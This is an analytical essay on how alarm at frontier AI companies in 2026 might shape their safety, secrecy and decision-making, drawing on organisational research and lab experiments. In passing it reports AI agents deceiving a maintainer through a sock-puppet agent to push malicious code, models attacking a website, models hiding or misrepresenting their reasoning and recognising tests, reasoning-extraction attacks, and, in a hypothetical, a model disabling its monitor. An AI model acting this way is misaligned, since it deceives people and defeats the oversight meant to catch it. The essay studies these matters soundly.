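# Would Fear Make AI Developers Safer, or More Rigid and Secretive?

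## What kind of fear, and what would count as safer

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. During 2026, many of their employees came to believe the systems they were building could soon do serious harm. A company is in a state of alarm when enough of its people share a belief like that.

A common hope is that a frightened company will become more careful, spend more on safety and stop its riskiest work. Another common expectation comes from organisational research on threat rigidity, a tendency under threat to take in less information, concentrate control and fall back on familiar responses. A company that reacted this way would listen to fewer people and tell outsiders less. A company could also react in both ways at once, for example by cancelling a dangerous training run while shutting out its outside evaluators.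 It would then be safer in one respect but harder to check. Whether fear helps therefore depends on what the company fears and what counts as an improvement.

### Who builds the models and who checks them

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls a general-purpose model "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses the amount of computation in training instead. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and it places extra duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

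The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a model in stages. Workers first collect and clean an enormous quantity of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the developer runs this data through a neural network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the network gradually learns its patterns. Post-training then adjusts the model, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the outputs it wants and penalises the ones it doesn't. Staff alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Engineers add filters and tools, and the company releases the finished system to customers or keeps it for its own staff. Internal use matters because a model can do damage without being released, as OpenAI's unreleased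 models did in 2026 when they attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Inside the company, safety researchers run the tests, and monitors read the step-by-step reasoning a model writes out before it acts. A board may also have a say. Outside checks are weaker. Brundage and colleagues found that most third-party assessments rest on public information and products anyone can use. Evaluators with deeper access usually get it through a private contract, and the developer can influence when and what they test and what they publish.

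Outside testing can still reveal useful information. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, of an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude. The agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete its task. When the project's human maintainer stood in the way, the agent set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued for accepting the code.

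SB 53 adds some legal pressure. Developers must publish a report before they deploy a frontier model, and must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not punish employees who report catastrophic risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. The law also lets them redact parts of their published safety frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security.

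### Alarm in late 2026

The starkest public warning that autumn came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers. He had led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and later served as head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. In November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, an annual series that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton hosts. He opened by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems would run events on Earth as humans do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them, including the US president, would have as much chance as a private citizen has against the US military. He put the odds of a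 takeover at about even if development continues as fast as possible.

A few days later, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said the risk for the coming year was nearer 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if developers rush ahead without precautions. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he had changed his mind partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. He was speaking for himself, not for the board.

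Nobody can check numbers like these, but they show how quickly opinion could change. The *International AI Safety Report*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, still rated the systems of that time as incapable of escaping human control.

One director's fear is also not the same as a company's, for which *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) gives better evidence. It draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said that many employees at the two companies no longer thought the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. People who talk to reporters are probably more worried than colleagues who don't. But *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had by then backed a petition on "pacing the frontier", one of several open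 letters signed by staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

It is less clear whether senior leaders share this alarm. Several employees told Mills that their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Yet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. Who is frightened matters because researchers can argue or resign, but a chief executive can stop a project.

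### Four fears

People at the same company who all describe themselves as worried may be worried about quite different things.

Fear of disaster is the fear that the company's own model will cause great harm. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in 2026 over this fear. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) describes his warning that the race to build ever stronger models threatened humanity's existence. Several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic endorsed his criticism.

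Fear of theft concerns the company's secrets: the trained model, the methods behind it, or the reasoning it produces. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, described outsiders who had been extracting the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models since early July. They did this by manipulating their exchanges with the models, without breaking any encryption. Such reasoning can help train a competing model, a practice called distillation.

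Another kind of fear is that a rival will get there first. In Toronto, Christiano described it as the attitude "if I don't do this, someone else will". *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports him as saying that it leads developers to press on even after they have recognised a problem.

Fear of blame is harder to identify, because few people admit to it. The nearest example is in Curi's reporting, where sources close to the companies said that executives had adapted as the political backlash grew and safety incidents drew more scrutiny. The sources also said that the companies expected some regulation anyway and were now trying to shape the rules in their favour. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an auditing bill in California. Its spokesperson attributed the company's positions to what it was seeing in its own technology.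 Both explanations may be true, and the public record doesn't show how much each mattered.

These fears should be considered separately because they encourage different behavior. Fear of a disaster is a reason to stop, fear of a rival is a reason to hurry, and fear of theft is a reason to restrict access. Fear of blame could lead a company to fix a fault or to hide it.

These fears can also overlap. In Christiano's argument, fear of theft and fear of rivals are both reasons to pause. Constantin reports that Christiano wants companies to pause work on better training methods until they can protect the results from theft. If a company builds something dangerous and holds it back, but an adversary can steal the model or the methods and carry on, holding back achieves little, and the company may feel it has to continue work it believes is unsafe. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated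 actors" had recently got inside systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that repairs might take six to 12 months. He conceded that few people share his view.

### Four outcomes

A company can react to fear in ways that look responsible and change nothing about the danger. Four outcomes are worth following separately:

- Breadth of attention: how many kinds of danger, and how many sources of information, the people in charge take seriously. A company that has just suffered a theft might put everyone on security and stop looking for faults in the model.
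- Where decisions are made: whether researchers and safety staff can still delay a release, or whether the choice has moved up to a few executives. Such a move is centralisation.
- Openness to outsiders: how much evaluators, regulators, independent researchers and journalists can see, and whether they can publish what they find.
- Actual safety results: whether the company's systems do less harm, or have become less likely to do it.

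Only the last of these is good in itself. Narrow attention is useful if it falls on the right danger, and a chief executive with full control can halt a training run in an afternoon. Openness is harmful if it lets a thief get the plans. People usually value broad attention, dispersed authority and openness because they expect these to help a company find and correct its mistakes, and that expectation should be tested against evidence.

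Safety results are also the hardest of the four to measure. Catastrophes are rare, so a year without one is only weak evidence of safety. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use, which the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "evaluation gap". Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a better test score after a scare might mean that a model is safer or that it has got better at recognising tests.

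Looking cautious doesn't make a developer safer either. Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed keeping the most powerful models in-house, but Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### Safety, security and secrecy

Safety means preventing the system from causing harm. Security means keeping intruders out and preventing leaks of valuable or dangerous information. Secrecy means withholding information for any reason. Companies sometimes use "safety" for all three, which makes their announcements hard to interpret.

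The three don't always go together. A company that withholds an embarrassing test result becomes more secretive without becoming more secure, and Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders who rely on public information often can't tell whether a developer has softened or dropped a negative finding. A company can also keep strong security while allowing scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues propose that some auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement, and publish only their conclusions. Accountants and penetration testers (people a company hires to attack its own computers) already work on similar terms.

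Often, though, one measure does two things at once. After the distillation campaign, OpenAI made its models' reasoning much harder to extract. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) gives the company's figures from an internal test. Attacks that tried to recover reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Software now checks for leaked reasoning in what the model sends to outside tools, and if a user edits an earlier message, the system drops the reasoning that followed it.

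OpenAI had a serious argument for this measure. In its experiments, smaller models learned more from exact reasoning than from summaries, in areas that included defensive security work, and the company worried about passing on skills that also help attackers. So the measure may well have a safety benefit of its own.

O'Shei objects that customers need to see the reasoning to follow what an agent is doing. The reasoning is an imperfect guide, but it is often the first sign that something has gone wrong, and without it a faulty process can run longer before anyone notices. Independent researchers who study the models through the same service would also lose access to it, though OpenAI's own staff presumably would not. The gain in security is large and has been measured, but no one has measured the loss of outside scrutiny. That loss may be smaller than it looks, since Mills's sources say that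 the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

### What newspapers, hospitals and governments can show

Only a few frontier developers have existed, for only a few years, and outsiders know little about how they work. Most research on frightened organisations is about other kinds, such as newspapers losing their business to the internet, hospitals dealing with fatal errors, and governments in a crisis. Each resembles an AI company in some way. Newspapers have commercial rivals, hospitals can make lethal mistakes and be blamed for them, and governments in a crisis must quickly and secretly make decisions they can't undo.

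Evidence from such places can show that a reaction to threat occurs among competent people with a lot at stake, and it can suggest which conditions make the reaction better or worse. It can't show how strong or how likely the effect would be at OpenAI or Anthropic, or that a reform which cut infections on a ward would make a language model less dangerous.

AI companies differ from hospitals and newspapers in some major ways. A hospital can count its infections, while an AI company has to rely on tests, and its models may detect that they are being tested. Conditions at AI companies also change faster. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, so a slow, careful response that suited a newspaper might come too late.

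The staff are also unusual. The best AI researchers are so scarce that pay packages have reached hundreds of millions of dollars, and Curi describes them openly challenging their executives and changing company policy, which few nurses or reporters could do. This leverage might make an AI company harder to centralise than most organisations, but it has limits. On October 1, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, in a matter that included work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to CNA's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' information* (2026).

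A reasonable rule is to give an analogy more weight when very different organisations react to threat in the same way, and less when the result depends on something an AI company lacks. Where AI companies have been through the same kind of scare, their own record should count for more than an analogy, even if it is short and they wrote much of it themselves.

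## Theories of how organisations react to threat

The idea that fear makes organisations rigid comes from a 1981 paper by the organisational researchers Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton. Two older theories predict nearly the opposite, that people who are failing or losing will search for something new and take bigger risks. Researchers have spent decades trying to work out when each prediction holds.

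### From threat to rigidity

The 1981 model starts with a change in an organisation's surroundings that people perceive as a threat. Amabile and Conti (1999), who applied the theory to a company that was cutting jobs, say it defines a threat as an outside event or circumstance that people expect to harm their vital interests. The threat then has two effects.

Under threat, people take in less information. A frightened person relies on existing beliefs, notices the most obvious signs and misses peripheral ones. In an organisation, messages arrive faster than managers can read them, so managers use fewer channels, simplify what they hear and fall back on what they already know. Control also tightens. Fewer, more senior people make the decisions, formal procedures multiply and managers cut costs.

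Taking in less information and leaving decisions to fewer people pushes an organisation towards its dominant response, which is whatever it has practised most and does almost automatically under pressure. The organisation has less reason to try anything else because fewer facts reach it, and fewer people are in a position to suggest an alternative.

The response then changes the threat, which the theory's original diagram, reproduced in Martins's doctoral dissertation *Threat Rigidity* (2017), shows as a feedback loop. If the familiar response works, the threat shrinks and the pressure eases, but if it fails, the threat grows and the organisation narrows and tightens further.

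Martins also sees a weakness in how the model orders events. Staw and his co-authors treated the loss of information and the tightening of control as happening at the same time, but Martins thinks the loss of information comes first, because managers then need control to enforce limits on who knows what. This is plausible for an AI company, because once it decides that a finding is too sensitive to circulate, someone has to decide who may see it.

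The other weak point is that "dominant response" can mean either continuing what the organisation does now or returning to what it used to do, and these can be opposites. An AI company that began with safety research and later turned to selling products might react to a threat by shipping its next product on time or by returning to its old caution, and the model would count either reaction as rigid.

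### When the familiar response is the right one

Staw and his co-authors thought threat rigidity could be useful, as Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) point out in *Organizing for Resilience*, though later writers have often used the term as the name of a mistake. Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of the 1981 paper, explains that a response that worked before will probably work again if the world is changing gradually, but that after radical change the old lessons stop applying and falling back on them makes the danger worse. Staw and his co-authors called the effect "two-edged" because it can raise either an organisation's chance of survival or its chance of extinction.

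When a company's servers come under a familiar kind of attack, it makes sense to let a few experienced engineers follow the standard procedure. The same procedure could be disastrous if the attacker is the company's own AI model and can read the messages the engineers use to coordinate.

Martins doubts that falling back on old responses helps much, arguing that a danger the organisation could handle that way would hardly be a threat. This goes too far, since a fire can be both deadly and familiar, which is why fire crews drill. Plotnick and Turoff's review, *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, accepts that learned responses sometimes work but concludes that they often fail against a threat that is large, unforeseen and new.

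Many of the dangers from frontier AI fit that description, so a frontier developer has reason to distrust its automatic responses to them. Stopping may be an exception, since it can help even before anyone understands the danger.

### Whom the group blames

People often forget that the model's prediction for groups depends on what they blame for the threat and whether they expect to win. When a group blames an outside cause and expects to win, its members draw together, support their leaders and press one another to agree. They ignore unusual proposals and play down dissent. Psych Safety observes that much of this feels like a virtue at the time. When the group blames its own failings or doesn't expect to win, the model predicts that unity will weaken, leaders will lose influence, dissent will appear and control will loosen.

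Greenaway and Cruwys (2019) later developed a similar idea from a larger body of research in *The source model of group threat*, arguing that threats from other groups strengthen a group's identity and relationships, while threats from inside can undermine them. Staw and his co-authors also suggested that an outside threat, more than closeness among members, might trigger groupthink, in which a group values agreement over judgement.

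Fear of rivals and thieves should unite an AI company because they are outside enemies, while fear of its own model should cause internal argument because the company made the model. The resignations, petitions and open letters of 2026 fit that prediction loosely, because a company contains more than one group. Executives worried about a rival may be uniting while researchers worried about the model fall out with them.

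If the prediction is right, a company that blames itself is more likely to hear bad news. But it may also find it harder to act on that news, because leaders who have lost authority can't easily enforce a stop.

### The evidence behind the model

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton combined three kinds of existing research: experiments on individuals under stress, mostly from the 1940s and 1950s; studies of cohesion and conformity in groups; and studies of organisations in crisis or decline. They argued that the same pattern appeared in all three, but ran no experiment of their own.

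They acknowledged that their conclusions were more speculative than they would have liked, because the three literatures used overlapping but different ideas of "threat" and "control". The parallel between a person and an organisation was a well-argued proposal that still needed testing. Stress narrows a person's attention through its effects on the mind, but a company's attention narrows because employees stop sending reports or managers stop reading them, which the company can fix by changing its rules. Even for individuals, the laboratory results are mixed. Laycock found in a doctoral thesis that people under threat were less likely to stick with one choice.

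### Theories that predict change

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described managers who compare performance with an aspiration level, the result they regard as good enough, and leave things alone until performance falls below it. Managers then start what Cyert and March called problemistic search, a hunt for a fix to that particular problem. They may look among solutions the company already has, in its research department or outside the company, and this search can lead to change.

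Managers search for ways to meet whichever target they missed. A developer whose targets are revenue and release dates can have a frightening year and still meet them all, in which case the theory would not predict a search. If it misses a release date, it will look for ways to release faster. Fear would prompt a search for better safety methods only if the developer already had a safety target it could miss.

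Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose between risky options. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, such as what they have now or what they expected to have, and each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before.

Suppose a company can either accept a certain loss of $500 million or take an even chance of losing $1 billion or nothing. The average loss is the same either way. Assume, for illustration, that a loss feels as large as the square root of its amount in millions. The certain loss then feels like −22.4 (−√500) and the gamble like −15.8 (half of −√1,000), so the company gambles. If the same sums were gains, the certain $500 million would feel better than the gamble (22.4 against 15.8), and the company would take the certain gain.

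*Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change* (George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2006) explains why organisational researchers treat the idea that a possible loss encourages risk-taking as a rival to threat rigidity. Organisations facing a loss search faster for solutions and pay more attention to new ones, which tend to be riskier than established routines. But taking more risks doesn't necessarily make a company safer. An AI developer that has fallen behind might try an untested safety method, or it might skip safety tests.

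Managers seem to gamble when they are behind, unless the possible losses are ruinous. *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns* (Laughhunn, Payne and Crum, 1980) studied 224 managers from the United States, Canada and Europe. When the possible losses were not ruinous, 71% preferred risk for results below their target, and this varied little with the size of the shortfall or whether the decision was personal or managerial. When 75 of the managers then faced possible ruinous losses, 64% of them switched to caution.

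That switch is encouraging if executives think an AI disaster would ruin their own company, but less so if the ruin they have in mind is losing the race.

### Attempts to reconcile the theories

In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), March and Zur Shapira concluded that managers give little attention to probability estimates, focus on critical targets, and distinguish sharply between taking a risk and gambling. The managers they interviewed agreed that missing a target justified more risk, as prospect theory predicts. But according to George and colleagues, the same managers also thought risk more acceptable when large assets made them confident of keeping control, and less acceptable when a lack of control made the decision feel like a bet.

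March and Shapira explained the difference by what managers focus on. Managers who focus on a missed target take risks to reach it, while those who focus on survival avoid risks. Pino Audia and Henrich Greve later added that reserves matter, because a company with plenty of resources can miss its target without coming close to failure.

Miller and Chen (2004) tested the model with company data in *Variable organizational risk preferences* and found partial support for it. The factors that affected risk-taking, and the strength of their effects, differed between companies doing well and companies doing badly, but the direction of the effects did not. A full switch from boldness to caution would have been stronger evidence for the model.

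If March and Shapira are right about probabilities, warnings like Paul Christiano's may have less effect than one would expect from their numbers. Raising the estimated chance of a takeover from 1% to 10% multiplies the expected harm by ten, but it may not sway an executive who thinks mainly about how much the company could lose or whether it will meet its next target. Martins notes another finding from the interviews, that managers sometimes delay or delegate a decision to avoid dealing with a bad outcome.

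In 1995, William Ocasio instead distinguished the theories by whether people know the odds. He observed that prospect theory deals with risky choices where people know roughly what could happen and how likely it is, while threat rigidity deals with situations where nobody knows the likelihoods. This implies that people will take risks when they can calculate them and fall back on habit when they can't. Ocasio also stressed that what an organisation notices in hard times depends on its culture, rules and internal politics.

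In an earlier working paper, *Failure-Induced Change and Threat-Rigidity Under Economic Adversity*, he described how organisations acquire these habits. When an organisation adopts a programme, its members remember it and are more likely to use it in the next decision. They can also learn programmes from other organisations in their field. An AI company could therefore have a ready response copied from a competitor.

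Martins objects that change and rigidity are not clearly distinct, because change can itself be a habit. A company that has reorganised after every past failure and now reorganises again is both changing its structure and following its routine. Ocasio's account is therefore hard for an outside researcher to test without knowing the company's history.

George and colleagues argue that an organisation's response to threat depends on what its managers expect to lose. They predict that managers who expect to lose resources, such as money, will lead the organisation to try unconventional things, while those who expect to lose control will make it conform to what respected organisations in its field already do. Managers often perceive both threats at once. In earlier studies, the two perceptions had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.56, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one.

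When managers can't tell which kind of loss they face, George and colleagues expect them to hedge by mixing substantive and symbolic actions, which may be inconsistent with each other. For instance, a company could publicly set up a new safety committee without changing its release schedule.

Theft of an AI company's methods would be a hard case for this scheme, because the company would lose both something valuable and control over it. *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism* (Asija and Ringov) found that the threat of losing knowledge can make a company's research less adaptable without anyone intending it. This supports the view that threat makes companies more rigid, at least in their research.

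Few studies compare the two theories directly. Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber (2001), in *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, measured loss of control separately from likely loss and found that threats, but not opportunities, had the effects that earlier work predicted. Martins criticises their measures because the researchers coded events in the companies' surroundings instead of asking executives how they saw those events. This is a serious criticism because every theory here is about perception.

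### What four decades of research left open

The 1981 paper had a very large following by 2025, but DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) found that researchers had done little to develop its theory and had often lost sight of its assumptions and core arguments. Their paper, *Old Habits Die Hard*, calls for better methods for following the effects over time and from individuals to whole organisations, and for work on which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions. These are basic questions for a theory more than 40 years old, and an AI company's board would need the answers before it could use the theory to predict how the company would react to a threat.

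Measurement is part of the problem. Martins points out that studies usually record what organisations did, although the theory is partly about what people noticed and thought. A company that keeps its strategy after a long and open argument can therefore look rigid from outside. "Rigid" can also mean different things. Clark Gilbert, in later research on newspapers, separates failing to move money from failing to change how people work.

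Martins tried to measure the steps directly by surveying 210 foreign-trade professionals in Brazil during a financial crisis. Restricted information and tighter control tended to occur together, and companies with more of both were worse at gathering market information and passing it on. Because the survey was done at a single point in time, it can't show which came first.

Sutcliffe and Vogus's more basic complaint is that researchers treat narrowing as inevitable. They argue that people with a sense of efficacy, the belief that they can act and that acting would make a difference, become less defensive and notice more. If they are right, two equally frightened companies could react differently because only one thinks it can do something useful. *Reexamining threat rigidity*, a 2009 conference paper by Plotnick, Turoff and Van den Eede, is also hopeful and recommends methods from crew training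 and from organisations that run dangerous equipment with few accidents.

### The same alarm at two companies

Suppose two AI companies, Halt and Launch, each discover that their unreleased model has been switching off the software that monitors it, and neither knows why. Both plan to release their model in six weeks, and a rival is about to release something similar. For years, Halt has stopped a test or a training run every few months and told its outside evaluators within a day. Launch has met its last 12 release dates, usually after a hard final month in which a few executives decide what to leave out.

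Threat rigidity predicts that both companies will narrow their attention and pass decisions upwards, but this reaction has opposite effects on safety. At Halt, a few senior people stop the model and call the evaluators, because that is Halt's usual practice. At Launch, a few senior people take over the release, repair the monitoring software, drop the tests that would cause delay and ship on time.

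Halt isn't safe in every case, though. If the model has already copied itself to a computer outside the company, stopping the company's own copy achieves little, and people busy with a familiar drill may be slow to look elsewhere. The theory also makes conflicting predictions about Halt's openness. Restricted information would lead Halt to tell outsiders less, while the dominant response would be to tell them as usual. Reporting would probably continue more reliably if a junior employee could do it without permission, since nobody at the top would have to choose it under pressure.

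Either company could react differently depending on whom its staff blame. If Launch's engineers conclude that their hurried training caused the fault, the theory predicts dissent and weaker control, and some of them might force a delay. If they suspect that a rival sabotaged the model, and they expect to win, the theory predicts that they will rally behind the release.

In Cyert and March's theory, each company's response depends on its targets. If Halt aims to have no unexplained monitoring failures, it has missed its target, so its staff search for the cause and may try methods they have never used. Launch has not missed a target yet. Its managers start searching when the release date is in danger, and they look for a way to keep it.

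Prospect theory gives a different reason for the same split. Using the earlier figures, suppose that stopping costs $500 million for certain, while releasing carries an even chance of costing $1 billion or nothing. Launch expected to release on time, so it sees stopping as a certain loss and prefers to gamble on releasing. Halt's budget already allows for a $500 million delay, so stopping leaves it where it expected to be, and releasing looks like an even chance of gaining or losing $500 million. Prospect theory holds that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, so Halt turns the gamble down. A company could therefore make stopping easier by budgeting for it.

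On March and Shapira's account, either company could become cautious or take the risk, depending on what its executives focus on. Executives who think the model could destroy the company would become cautious. Those focused on the release target would take the risk, especially if the company has enough money for them to feel in control. But if Launch's executives believe that losing to the rival would destroy the company, they may see releasing the model as the cautious choice.

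Ocasio's answer depends on whether anyone can estimate the danger. If neither company knows why the model disables its monitor, both fall back on habit, so Halt stops and Launch ships. But suppose Launch's researchers find that the fault occurs in three of every 1,000 runs and would take two weeks to repair. The executives can then weigh the risk, and they might depart from habit and accept a short delay. Better measurement could change Launch's decision without changing how afraid anyone there is.

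George and colleagues would expect the response to depend on the kind of loss. If the executives mainly see the threat as a loss of control over a model, both companies would be likely to copy what leading developers normally do. That would help if the industry's custom were to stop and report the problem, and hurt if it were to release the model and fix it later.

If Halt stops, that does little to show which theory is right, because nearly all of them allow for it. Launch is the better test. If it stopped the release and called in outsiders, despite having no practice at either and no target that required it, that would be real evidence against threat rigidity.

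## Experiments on people and teams under threat

Psychologists have studied fear by threatening students, naval trainees and officer cadets with electric shocks, tear gas, thin air or public embarrassment, though nobody can run a similar randomized experiment on AI companies. Frightened people in these experiments usually consider less information, but whether their leaders also take more control seems to depend on the task. Other researchers have tested frightening messages, such as health warnings, and found that fear does more good when people believe they can do something about the danger.

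### Choosing too soon

In 1987 the psychologist Giora Keinan asked 101 undergraduates to solve decision problems on a computer. Some expected electric shocks they could control, some expected shocks they couldn't control, and the rest expected none. Students in both groups that expected shocks were more likely to answer before they had looked at all the options, and they moved between the options without any system. How students searched was also related to how often they answered correctly.

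Keinan set no time limit, so lack of time, which people often blame for bad decisions in a crisis, doesn't explain the results. Having some control over the shocks didn't help the students, which is hard to reconcile with Sutcliffe and Vogus's view that people who feel able to act become more attentive.

Neuroscience News' *Stress Diminishes Our Capacity to Sense New Dangers* describes a two-day experiment at New York University on how people learn that a danger has changed. On the second day, the researchers began pairing shocks with previously safe images. Stressed participants reacted less strongly to the new danger than the others and were slower to learn that the images were no longer safe. An AI company faces a similar problem when a model its staff have come to trust begins to misbehave.

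### Who decides in a frightened team

In 1985 Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly studied 24 groups in a management simulation called Tycoon. Groups under threat processed less information, as threat rigidity predicts, but they didn't centralise their decisions any further. Four years later, Linda Argote, Marlene Turner and Mark Fichman did find more centralisation in groups under threat.

In *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, Driskell and Salas (1991) found that leaders listened more under stress. They recruited 78 male students at a US Navy technical school and paired each with a partner shown on a screen. For each of 25 slides, the student chose which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white, saw his partner's choice, and then made a final decision. The partner was actually a recording, either of a "Lieutenant Webster", who outranked the student, or of a "Seaman Webster", whom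 the student outranked. The researchers chose patterns that gave no real basis for a right answer and had the partner disagree most of the time.

Some of the students expected tear gas, which they knew from training to be very unpleasant, to enter the room during the task, though none did. They also believed that the team's score would depend on their answers alone. When the partner disagreed, students paired with the lieutenant switched to his answer 43% of the time without the threat and 59% with it. Students paired with the seaman switched 27% of the time without the threat and about 40% with it. Students deferred more to partners of both ranks under threat, by similar amounts.

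Driskell and Salas regard this as good news about leaders, since in real situations a leader would rarely do worse by considering what others think. But the slides had no right answer, so the experiment can't show that listening more led to better decisions.

Extra deference from juniors is more worrying. Driskell and Salas describe a flight-simulator study in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach to landing. A quarter of the simulated flights crashed because the first officer failed to take over. A junior researcher who thinks a model is unsafe may likewise have to overrule someone senior at a critical moment.

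In *Power to the Edge… Also under Threat?* (2010), Kamphuis, a researcher at the Dutch institute TNO, objects that choosing between two patterns hardly requires a team. Kamphuis wanted a task that nobody could do alone, so 81 civilians worked in teams of three to plan the evacuation of a group of people from hostile territory. One member handled intelligence, another logistics, and the third led the team. Each received different messages about rebels, roads and weather, mixed with irrelevant news from home.

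Teams in the threat condition believed they were in a study of performance at high altitude. They worked in a climate chamber where they thought the oxygen might fall to the level found at 6,000 metres, although it never changed. A physician told them that such a drop could cause headaches, heart palpitations, vomiting and fainting.

Kamphuis analysed 26 teams, 13 in each condition, and reported the differences as values of *d*, the gap between the two conditions' averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much results vary within a condition. By a common rule of thumb, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

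The threatened teams opened fewer of the relevant messages that were easy to overlook (*d* = 0.72) and deliberated less by email (1.05). Their leaders were more controlling (1.17), and members were worse at getting information to the colleague who needed it (0.90). The threatened teams also made many more errors in their evacuation plans (2.06). If errors followed a bell curve, the average threatened team would have made more than about 98% of the unthreatened teams.

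With only 13 teams in each condition, that last figure is probably too high. Three of the eight results Kamphuis reports, including the one on overlooked messages, are statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes the direction of the effect in advance. The results on leadership and errors are stronger, although the leadership measure came from questionnaires.

The navy and evacuation experiments may have had different results because their leaders had different amounts of information. A navy student had one partner and no other source of help, so he had a reason to listen. Kamphuis's leaders had a stream of messages and two colleagues to coordinate, and cutting discussion was one way to cope. Driskell and Salas suggested that a leader might listen more in a small group but rely on a few trusted subordinates in a large organisation, which has many sources of information.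 A frontier developer is a large organisation, so its leaders are more likely to behave as Kamphuis's did.

Kamphuis gives a real example from Iraq, where a military company's commanders mistook a large ambush for a small hit-and-run attack and made conflicting reports fit that belief. They sent a reaction force straight into the ambush and refused valuable help from their battalion.

Training may prevent some of this harm. In a second experiment, with 174 Dutch officer cadets in 58 teams, some teams first trained by clarifying each member's role and discussing how to combine what they knew. Threat made the untrained teams, but not the trained ones, less aware of who knew what and worse at coordinating and monitoring one another's performance.

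This result matters for AI companies that respond to theft with compartmentalisation, limiting each employee to the information their own project needs. Employees who don't know what their colleagues are working on will find it hard to get a warning to the right person. But the cadets benefited from knowing who held which information, and a company could teach its staff that without sharing the secrets.

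### Groups that fear looking bad

In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992), Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues studied groupthink using the threat of embarrassment, which is closer to what most office workers fear than physical harm is. They gave 180 undergraduates, in groups of three, a case in which work kept piling up at an ageing worker's station on a car-parts assembly line, and asked each group for a solution. Two coders rated the solutions from 1, for an idea that the facts of the case ruled out, to 7, for an excellent one such as rotating the workers every hour.

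The researchers told some groups that a camera was recording them and that tapes of badly functioning groups would be shown in classes on campus and at companies. They also made some groups more cohesive by giving them a name and asking them to list what they had in common. The other groups listed their differences.

Threat helped the less cohesive groups, whose average score was 3.87 with it and 2.32 without it. Cohesive groups scored 2.39 under threat and 3.40 without it, though this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers repeated the experiment with 123 students, all in cohesive groups, and found a similar drop, from 3.66 without the threat to 2.17 with it.

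The second round also included groups that faced the same threat but had an excuse for doing badly. The researchers played background music, told these groups it would probably hurt their performance, and put up a sign so that anyone watching the tape would know about the music. These groups did as well as the groups under no threat, scoring 3.68. The music itself had made no difference in an earlier test with 40 groups.

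Turner and colleagues think that cohesive groups under threat protect their image by handicapping themselves, so that they have something to blame if they fail. An excuse provided in advance makes this unnecessary. An AI company could offer a similar excuse by announcing before a project starts that a delay for safety reasons won't count against the team. But an excuse can also protect careless work, a risk the experiment didn't test.

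By the same reasoning, Turner and colleagues expect some standard remedies for groupthink, such as calling in outside experts or appointing someone to argue the other side, to work only if they make the group feel less threatened, and to do harm if they add to the threat. An AI company still needs outside evaluators, but its staff may use them better if the evaluators arrive early, while a team can still change its plans without embarrassment.

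A company probably can't learn from its staff whether threat is harming their decisions. Members of the threatened groups didn't notice, or didn't admit, that they were deciding badly. If anything, they reported being less likely to settle for the first acceptable solution.

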